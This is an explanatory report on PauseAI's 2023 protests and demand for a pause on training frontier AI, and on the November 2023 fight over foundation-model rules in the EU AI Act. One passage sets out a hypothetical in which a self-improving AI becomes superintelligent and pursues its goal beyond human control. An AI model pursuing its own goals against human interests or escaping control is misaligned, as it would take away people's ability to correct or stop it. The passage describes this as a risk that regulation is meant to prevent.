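# PauseAI and the foundation-model rules of the EU AI Act in 2023

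## PauseAI's Brussels protest and its demands, May to early November 2023

*Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* describes the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) as the world's first comprehensive legal regime for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and negotiations over the final text lasted through the second half of 2023. In May 2023 a new advocacy group, PauseAI, came to Brussels to ask for something more drastic, an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safely. The group calls this a pause.

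### The AI Act and foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Chatbot providers would have had to tell users they were dealing with a machine. Most other software would have faced no new duties.

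This design suits a system with one purpose, but it poorly suits a foundation model, which is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, is an example. The same model can draft letters, write code or rank job applicants, and its developer cannot know in advance which use a customer will choose. Under the 2021 draft, a firm that built a hiring tool on such a model would have carried the high-risk duties, while the model's developer, who alone knew how it was made, would have carried few or none. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months this gap had gone from a specialist concern to a central issue in the debate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on the developers of foundation models themselves.

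Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The Commission drafts it, and then the Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, in which member-state governments negotiate and vote, each adopt their own version. Small teams from the Parliament and the Council then negotiate a single text in a closed meeting called a trilogue, in which the Commission also takes part. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the result. Negotiating the AI Act was a long job, since the final law has 113 articles on more than 100 pages, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the governments. The trilogues began in June and ran into trouble in November over a German, French and Italian proposal on foundation models, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned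 with risks from powerful technologies, attacked in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023).

### The protest at Microsoft

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. He did so out of urgency, telling Khatsenkova (2023) in the Euronews report *Could AI lead us to extinction?* that he saw a real chance of someone inventing a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months". A superintelligent machine is one that outthinks humans in practically every field. By mid-June the group had nearly 300 members.

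PauseAI (2023) announced the Brussels protest for May 23, from 11:45 to 13:00, outside the Microsoft Innovation Center at Rue Montoyer 51. The volunteers wanted governments, and "the EU, specifically", to organize a summit on the risks of AI and to pause AI development until society is sufficiently prepared. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was, in their view, racing against companies such as Google and Anthropic. Politico reported five protesters.

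On its *About Us* page, PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its first public action, but its list of past protests includes two earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London on May 19 and at OpenAI in San Francisco on May 20. PauseAI marks two other entries on the list as unofficial, but not these. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma's founding group organized itself, but the list does not show whether it was.

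The press release, in Dutch and English, does not mention the AI Act. The closest reference is a remark that a pause is needed to "work on AI legislation". The omission is striking for a protest in Brussels, because two parliamentary committees had approved a draft with duties for foundation models less than two weeks before the protest, and the full Parliament was to vote three weeks after it. PauseAI used the protest to ask for a summit, although the Parliament was an obvious target nearby for a group that wanted to strengthen those duties.

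On June 14, the day the Parliament adopted its position on the Act, Khatsenkova reported that PauseAI was lobbying the EU to halt the release of stronger systems. But the lobbying she describes had the same goal as the protest, an international summit that Meindertsma wanted the EU to take the lead in calling. She mentions no meeting with an official and no amendment to the Act.

### Why a summit

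PauseAI's case for a summit starts from competition between companies. A company that stops training stronger models loses ground to those that continue, so none will stop by itself, and safety work suffers because it slows a company down. PauseAI concludes that governments must impose the pause. But a government that stops its own companies gives other countries an advantage, so it has a reason not to go first. As Meindertsma told Khatsenkova, "Nations compete just like companies compete." On this argument, governments need to agree to pause together, and leaders reach such agreements at summits.

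Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had popularized the word "pause". It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs did not pause quickly. PauseAI cited the letter and its more than 27,000 signatures, but had dropped the call for labs to pause voluntarily and asked Microsoft only to "support" a pause.

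In July 2023, Meindertsma wrote a longer defense for Time with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival. They argue that the race is dangerous because an AI that can do nearly all human tasks can also do AI research. It could then improve its successors, which could improve theirs, until the process produced superintelligence. Such a system would pursue whatever goal it had, and people could not stop it if that goal conflicted with human interests. The leading labs hope to give it good values, an approach known as alignment. Barten and Meindertsma reply that nobody agrees on which values those should be, and that developers cannot yet make even current models reliably do what anyone wants. Humans usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but the first error with superintelligence could leave no chance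 to try again.

They compare the outcome to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in which everybody can predict that he will win but not which moves he will make. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that intelligence alone does not decide a contest. A weak player can beat a strong chess program that starts without its queen, and Carlsen's record rests on many past games, whereas there is no record of conflicts between humans and AI. This is a good objection to the certainty of the comparison, but it does less to weaken the case for a pause, which requires only a substantial risk of losing.

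PauseAI did not consistently claim that countries cannot move first. In the July article, Barten and Meindertsma wrote that because the leading labs were in the United States and the United Kingdom, those two countries could impose a pause "on very short notice" and leave the wider treaty for later. When announcing a June 29 protest in London, PauseAI (2023) quoted protesters who wanted Britain to adopt a national pause as a precedent for others. These positions are compatible if a national pause is a first step towards a treaty. But the statements about national pauses weaken the claim that a summit is necessary, and they do not explain why the EU, home to few of the leading labs, should matter except as a convener.

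### The claim about AI researchers

In its Brussels press release, PauseAI said that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI will wipe out humanity at 10% or more. It asked who would fly in an airplane if half its engineers gave the same odds of a crash.

The figure almost certainly comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. Three of the survey's questions are relevant to the claim.

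- In the first, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave this outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.
- Another question, for a random subset, concerned the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%.
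- A different subset received the same question with a cause attached, namely human inability to control future advanced AI. Here the median was 10%.

Only the last wording yields "half" and "10%" exactly. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* reports that 162 people answered it, about 4% of those AI Impacts had contacted, and that 81 of them said 10% or more. The median answer was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, although extinction through loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that this could be due to chance differences between the subsets of respondents, or to people's well-known tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one.

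AI Impacts partly answers the complaint about numbers in its *FAQ*. It explains that it assigns variants of a question at random to check whether the wording affects the answers, and that every respondent also received the similar question about extremely bad outcomes. The 48% on that question is therefore better support for PauseAI than the 81 people. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports a similar result from a follow-up survey, in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on wording, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%.

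A fair version of the claim would be that close to half of the researchers who answered saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. PauseAI attributed the respondents' views to all AI researchers and replaced a broader category of disaster with the end of humanity. The airplane comparison also leaves out how far off the respondents thought the machine was. Their aggregate forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2059, much later than Meindertsma's "couple of months", though they answered before ChatGPT appeared and might have given earlier dates a year later.

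### What the pause would consist of

In the July article, Barten and Meindertsma defined the pause as a government ban on training any model likely to exceed GPT-4 in capability. Regulators would judge this before training by how much computation the developer planned to use, and would lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. They thought enforcement was realistic because only large companies and data centers could train such models. They also thought an international AI agency would help in the medium term, and wanted China to take part. Later, governments would regulate hardware so that new consumer devices could not be used for large-scale training.

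Development could resume only once authorities were convinced that training and deploying a given model would not risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. To cross that red line, developers would first have to solve the alignment problem "decisively", and society would have to address the question of whose values count. It is hard to see how anyone could certify this, and in practice the pause might never end.

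PauseAI's website presents the same program as a treaty for all UN member states. The fullest version dates from October 9, 2024, so its details may be later than the 2023 protests, although the main elements match the July article. PauseAI (2024) wants an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve each deployment and any new training run above a certain size. The suggested threshold for training runs is one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is low compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3, from 2020.

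The rule is stricter for general systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could train them only if their safety "can be guaranteed", so they could never train them if nobody solves alignment. Under the 2024 text, a model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centers and rewarding whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

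PauseAI would allow a model to be deployed only after independent testers have looked for dangerous capabilities and found none, but it says regulators should not rely on such tests alone. It also proposes banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Because training gets cheaper every year, it would eventually consider limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving computer hardware.

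PauseAI's demands focused mainly on the stage before training. PauseAI (2023) explained in its call for the October protests that once a developer has achieved a new capability, it is very difficult to control its spread. Someone can copy or steal a finished model, and a ban on selling it would come too late.

### From London to Bletchley Park

Britain, not the EU, took up the idea of a summit, announcing on June 7 that it would host one in the autumn. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, PauseAI writes that its primary goal was to persuade one government to do this, and that the announcement came "just 5 weeks" after its first protest. By its own dates, the interval was under three weeks. That is very little time for a handful of protesters to have influenced a government, and the page offers no evidence that they did. But the announcement gave PauseAI a date and a place,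 and the group turned its attention to the summit.

*Summit ministers outreach campaign (e-mails)* is a post, probably from August 2023, in PauseAI's Discord, the chat server where its volunteers organize. The user hurt-tomato proposed finding out which ministers would attend the summit, guessing that they would be foreign ministers, and sending them convincing emails about the urgency of the matter. The user also suggested changing the message: "We should consider focusing on pre-training checks, instead of pause." The user reasoned that strict enough checks could amount to a pause, while weak ones could mean doom, and that either way the world needed an international body able to "press the brakes". This was one volunteer's suggestion, and the post does not show that anyone sent the emails. Pre-training checks are still the most conventional request in PauseAI's material from that year,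 since officials already license medicines and power plants on the same principle.

On October 21, PauseAI and its partners held protests in several countries, as the allied group Campaign for AI Safety (2023) confirmed afterwards. An announcement in September had included Brussels, but the final list, which the organizer Holly Elmore posted the day before the protests, did not. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, counted seven locations in six countries, including London, The Hague and San Francisco. PauseAI's press release had promised protests in eight countries and listed Berlin and Jerusalem, but it also left out Brussels. The public message did not soften, and Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, reported that the London protesters called for a "global moratorium".

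PauseAI came closest to judging the AI Act in its October call, though it again did not name the Act. It wrote that legislation on AI safety was in preparation, "but not a single measure would actually prevent or delay superintelligent AI", and blamed lobbying by company executives. The claim about the measures was accurate for the Act. Even the Parliament's version, the strictest under negotiation, required developers to assess and reduce risks but gave no authority the power to forbid a training run for fear of superintelligence. Someone who accepts PauseAI's standard would therefore find little in the trilogues worth fighting over.

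The organizers were more open about their doubts among themselves. In an October 12 forum post, *The International PauseAI Protest*, Miller, Elmore and joepio (Meindertsma's user name) (2023) listed the questions on which their campaign depended. Chips might keep improving during a pause, so developers could jump to far larger models the day it ended. Freely available models might make a pause unenforceable. Protests might turn AI safety into a partisan issue or use up goodwill that other advocates needed with governments, but they might also make moderate regulation easier to pass by giving politicians a public mandate. The organizers called only one answer clear, that the risk without a pause is unacceptable.

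On November 1 PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, the English country house where the summit opened that day. PauseAI (2023) now demanded "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and repeated that no draft law would prevent a superintelligence. The demand had poor prospects from the start, since Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already called a pause "premature" and said he expected no "hard controls". The 28 participating countries signed a declaration that acknowledged risks from AI, including problems of control, but did not commit them to stop training any AI systems. PauseAI considered the declaration an important first step but far from enough, and continued to call for a binding treaty at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

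## The French, German and Italian move against binding rules, November 2023

A week after the Bletchley Park summit, EU governments split over whether developers of foundation models should have any binding duties. France, Germany and Italy thought the measures then in preparation were too strong and wanted the companies to regulate themselves, although PauseAI had dismissed all of those measures as too weak to stop a superintelligent AI. For most of November, it was unclear whether the dispute would prevent the AI Act from being adopted.

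### The rules under negotiation

The Parliament's text of June 14, 2023, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave every provider of a foundation model the same basic duties, which it had to meet before releasing the model. There was no exception for small companies or for those that gave their models away under open-source licenses. A provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, throughout development, and document any risks it could not remove;
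- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct a system), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them, for instance with independent experts;
- follow standards on energy use, once these existed;
- write documentation and instructions that allowed other companies to build lawful products on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
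- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to tell people they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Parliament left the definition of "appropriate" largely to technical standards and benchmarks.

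The governments unanimously adopted their initial position in December 2022, according to the chronology in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It dealt with general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The Parliament instead wanted to regulate the model underneath the product.

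A tiered approach was supposed to bridge this gap. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) relays a report that the Commission suggested the idea orally at the trilogue of October 2 and 3. Spain then expanded it to three tiers, which the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) summarizes. All providers would document their models, run benchmark tests and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Vetted outsiders would also red-team "very capable" foundation models, which Spain wanted to identify by the computing power used in training. Another tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

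According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), the trilogue of October 24 produced no agreement on foundation models, but a deal on tiers seemed close. The Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for everyone. In a draft of November 5, Spain proposed that providers of the most powerful models register them, assess their systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) and undergo audits. The two sides still disagreed about who should define the top tier, because the Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. The strict duties could not apply until the top tier was defined.

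Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish enforcement proposal of November 7, under which the Commission alone would investigate providers and could demand access to their models and impose sanctions.

### From the working party to the December trilogue

Two days later, on November 9, several governments objected to any rules for foundation models. France and Germany led the opposition, with Italy's support, in the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials prepare the Council's positions. Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that they thought the law should regulate AI systems according to their risk and not single out the models.

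A technical meeting with the Parliament on November 10 ended early when the Parliament's representatives left together because Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance of passing. Five days later he put it at 50%.

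The three governments circulated a joint non-paper on Saturday, November 18, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The press reported its contents the next day. "This is a declaration of war," an unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Voss also rejected the proposal. In a post quoted in Meyer's *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), he argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for.

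The three governments could probably block binding rules in the Council. A law of this kind needs a qualified majority there, meaning at least 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of that population and needed only one more government on their side to block the rules. Table.Media concluded on November 21 that no majority for statutory rules on foundation models was in sight.

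The Commission circulated a compromise text on November 19. It kept two tiers but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. All providers would publish model cards (short data sheets about a model), and those whose models posed a systemic risk would also accept extra monitoring. Kohn and van Neerven note that the text provided for non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions.

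Another technical meeting on November 27 made no progress. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the Parliament would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Spain replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

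The next day, however, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent the governments a draft that went further, in a note with the same title as its earlier chronology. All providers would have to evaluate and document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A model would count as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Spain had probably said less on November 27 because it had no mandate to go further, and it used this draft to request one.

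The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss the draft on December 1. On that day, Stanford CRFM (2023) described the Council as still divided, with France, Germany and Italy favoring self-regulation. The Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and Kohn and van Neerven estimated that negotiators needed a deal by about February. The question was still unresolved when the trilogue opened on December 6. Negotiators settled it within 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that they did so largely on the Parliament's terms.

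### What "mandatory self-regulation" meant

France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) supports the Act in general but opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models. The governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only mandatory element was that each developer would have to publish a model card, which might give the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. All other commitments would go into the codes. The Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described these commitments as voluntary, but binding on any provider, large or small, that signed up.

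An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report violations to it, and it would make suspected violations public. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct reported breaches. Officials would first have to analyze the failures and assess the impact of a penalty system. Because the sanctions concerned transparency, they would not apply to a developer who honestly described a dangerous model.

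The non-paper would mainly have required providers to describe their models. Unlike the June text, it would not have required them to reduce the risks they found, check their training data, bring in independent experts or reach any particular level of safety. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that companies already used them widely, so the one compulsory element would have changed little. It also complained that developers write their own cards without outside checks. That is slightly unfair, because the governance body could have checked the cards, although the non-paper gave it no right to examine the models.

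Kohn and van Neerven called the move a U-turn. The three governments did reverse themselves on the tiers, but they had not abandoned the Council's position of December 2022, and they still accepted rules for general-purpose systems. In Meyer's example, the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powers it.

### Regulating uses or models

The governments mainly argued that the risks of AI lie in how it is applied. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, made the same case in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and nobody proposes to regulate the language. Mensch saw a language model as a more abstract tool for programming computers, and found nothing in its behavior that justified treating it differently.

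The comparison works for harms that depend on the setting. For example, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on who uses it and how. But a program in C does what its programmer wrote, whereas a foundation model has abilities and errors that the company building on it did not choose and often cannot detect. The Future of Life Institute argued that biased training data leads to more discriminatory output whatever the product developer does. A closer analogy would be a faulty compiler. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, so its defects can end up in any program that people build with it, and its maker is best placed to fix them.

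Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that Google made a similar argument to governments in October, saying that the top tier was like regulating the details of a car's production instead of conducting crash tests. This is a poor argument against Spain's scheme, because its red-teaming by outsiders is about as close to a crash test as a model can get.

If the law regulates only uses, the burden also falls on the firms that build products on a model, as it would have under the 2021 draft. The Future of Life Institute noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised this problem on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. A model card would have helped them somewhat, but a small firm is in no position to demand more information from OpenAI. The argument about uses is therefore a good reason to regulate uses, but it does not show that the law should exempt models.

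The governments also wanted the Act to regulate applications and "not the technology as such". A technology-neutral law ages better than one built around the methods of a particular year. The European AI Forum, an association, argued in a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies that the FLOP threshold would need constant updating and be easy to evade. It went too far in claiming that FLOP do not correlate with capabilities at all, since larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. The draft of November 28 addressed most of this objection by letting the Commission change the thresholds and designate models that fell below them, and by allowing a provider above a threshold to argue that its model posed no systemic risk.

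The argument from uncertainty was more persuasive. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told Reuters that the technological and legal terrain "has not yet been defined". In 2023 nobody knew how to write an adequate safety test for a foundation model into law, and experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a statute. That is a good reason to put the details into codes, but the duties themselves can still be mandatory. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, and that the Commission could not prevent it. Under the November 28 draft, a provider could use an approved code to show that it met its legal duties, or it would have to show this in another way.

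### Protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would put them further behind their American and Chinese competitors. This was a serious argument against the June text, which would have required Mistral, with about 20 employees, to have a quality management system and do the same risk assessments as Google. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that such rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

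By November, however, the negotiators had moved on to tiered rules, and the strictest duties would have fallen mainly on companies from outside Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten providers would be in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The three governments still rejected the tiers. According to Reuters, they reasoned that lighter rules for small European providers would look like an advantage but could reduce trust in those providers and lose them customers. If so, that is a reason to treat all providers alike, but it supports strict rules for everyone as much as lenient ones.

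In October, Aleph Alpha had endorsed a stricter proposal than the non-paper. Its joint statement with the European AI Forum proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all models. Providers that did not publish their models and risk documentation would also need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. The non-paper made none of this testing compulsory. Aleph Alpha took a different position in its lobbying papers, which the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, insisting that the law should regulate only applications.

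An exemption for all developers would have most benefited the dominant American companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies, expected Europe to produce mainly applications that run on American models. If he was right, the exemption would have shifted costs from American suppliers to their European customers. Mensch later described the final Act as "perfectly manageable for us". It does contain binding rules for models, but they are lighter than those the Parliament had proposed in June.

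### The lobbying

The large American companies had been asking for lighter rules all year, though their requests differed. Google (2023) proposed in October that voluntary codes should determine how to assess risks, which models to cover and what developers should do about the risks. The three governments asked for something similar a month later, but this does not show that they got the idea from Google. Microsoft wanted duties to apply only to the most capable models, and it wanted no references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. On November 27, six industry associations called for "co-regulation" of foundation models.

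Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. It also counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered by October 12, of which 185 (67%) were with industry and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Since 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the June vote, the Parliament figures are weak evidence about the dispute in November.

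In a later article, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that 78% of high-level Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with "corporate interests", but it did not give the counts or explain the difference from the earlier 87%. The most likely reason is that the first article appeared during the negotiations, while the second could cover the whole year. For the share to fall that far, the Commission would have had to hold about eleven more meetings, none of them with industry, or a larger number of which only some were with industry. The organization may also have counted differently, as "corporate interests" is not quite the same category as the one in the first article. Neither percentage shows how much influence the meetings had.

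The evidence of company influence is more direct in Paris and Berlin. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. He wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and its founder joined the cabinet at its August retreat. The German government then adopted the company's position that the law should regulate applications and not models. This does not prove that the company persuaded the government, which wanted a domestic AI industry and so had its own reasons to agree.

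In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations, in which Mistral had argued for European independence from American technology. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reported these suspicions but offered no evidence that the two companies had been negotiating in November.

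## The campaign to keep the rules, and PauseAI's place in it

The companies had been lobbying all year, but their opponents had little more than two weeks between the publication of the non-paper and the trilogue of December 6. They circulated at least four open letters, two petitions and an opinion poll. Some campaigners shared PauseAI's fear of superintelligent AI, but most wanted binding rules for other reasons.

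### Groups concerned with extreme risk

The Future of Life Institute campaigned under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct. It used its newsletter, which had more than 41,000 subscribers, to urge European lawmakers to include foundation models in the Act (*Save the EU AI Act*, 2023). It also published a web page against the exemption and a table comparing the proposals. Risto Uuk, who leads its EU research, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, argued in an op-ed that leaving the models unregulated would hurt startups.

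Eight months earlier the institute had asked for a pause in training the largest models, but in November it wrote mostly about the costs that an exemption would shift onto small European firms. On its web page it also warned that models could give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens, but did not ask for any halt.

ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, made a similar choice. In October it had polled the British public with YouGov, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports that 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The EU was not considering such a ban, and ControlAI defended the rules it had proposed for foundation models. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* gives two reasons: developers cannot predict what their models will be able to do, and an exemption would have left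 small businesses liable for harms the models caused.

For this campaign, ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll, published on November 29, with 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damages, rather than users or the smaller businesses that distribute or deploy the models.

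If 1,000 was the total, the poll reached about 250 people per country, enough to show large majorities but too few for close comparisons between countries. Few people would choose to blame a small business or a user for someone else's faulty product, which makes the liability result less impressive. Respondents who supported regulation might also have accepted a code of conduct as a form of it. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless wrote that the three governments' position was opposed to that of "over 80% of the European public polled". That figure matches the answer on liability, but support for regulation was lower.

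Two smaller organizations also argued against the exemption. Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), told Table.Media on November 24 that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models, but that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* criticized the three governments' proposal and was closer to PauseAI's concerns because it listed loss of control among the possible dangers of AI.

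### Rights groups and lobbying watchdogs

Avaaz, a campaigning organization known for online petitions, wrote to the participants in the trilogue about two weeks before they met. Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act* lists twelve signatories, among them the Future of Life Institute, Corporate Europe Observatory, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the European Public Service Union. They made two requests:

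- keep the Parliament's requirement that anyone using a high-risk AI system, whether a public body or a company, first assess its effects on fundamental rights;
- reject any suggestion that voluntary codes of conduct are enough to regulate general-purpose AI models.

The signatories cited social media in their case against voluntary codes. They argued that EU codes had failed to contain disinformation and hate speech, and that platforms made significant changes only once the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, obliged them to assess and reduce the harms of their services. This comparison of the same firms before and after a binding rule is better evidence than a general distrust of companies. But it does not show that regulators knew which duties to impose on a foundation model, the difficulty that the three governments had raised.

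Avaaz also had a petition with more than 250,000 signatures. But its signers supported the impact assessments as well as the rules for models, so the total does not show how many cared about the rules for models. The business support Avaaz cited, from an investor alliance and 89% of the small Spanish AI firms it had polled, was only for the assessments.

For Amnesty International, foundation models were part of a broader campaign on AI. In its November 2023 statement *EU*, Secretary General Agnès Callamard told France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the negotiations and called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". Most of her examples concerned states using AI for surveillance, policing, welfare decisions and border control. During the prolonged final negotiations, 70 civil society groups and 34 individual experts sent the letter in Amnesty International's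 *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). They were protesting against police uses of AI, so they should not be counted as supporters of the foundation-model rules.

Corporate Europe Observatory contributed mainly its research on lobbying. On the day the trilogue opened, it also issued a statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), in which its researcher Bram Vranken compared the technology companies to the tobacco industry, which governments eventually barred from lobbying public health officials. The organization thought the companies had already won something, whatever happened that night, because negotiators had agreed to let them judge for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

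In Italy, digital-rights campaigners pressured their government. Hermes Center's *Don't Spy EU* called on politicians who could influence Italy's position in the Council to act against it. The campaigners also asked a national network of AI professors and professional associations to spread the news.

### Researchers and small businesses

On November 26 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the AI4People Institute, wrote to President Macron, Prime Minister Meloni and Chancellor Scholz. Members of the institute's network co-signed. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) introduces the letter and defends the Parliament's text in full, especially the part on foundation models. Davies attributes a letter with the same date and addressees, almost certainly this one, to Atomium, a European science and democracy organization.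 The signatories warned that companies regulating themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns".

AI4People went further in its introduction, accusing the three governments of representing "non-European interests". The accusation overlooked Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Two days later a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), they warned that if the Act dropped foundation models, people would regard a weakened or failed law as "a historic failure".

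Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups signed another letter in support of Spain's tiered approach. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) gives no exact date, but the letter mentions the White House executive order on AI of October 30, so it came after that. The signatories argued that other governments were mostly relying on non-binding measures, while Europe could enforce rules on models used around the world. They called Spain's proposal balanced and saw it as a refinement of the Parliament's position. The campaigners thus agreed that codes of conduct were not enough, but some wanted the June text and others were content with tiers.

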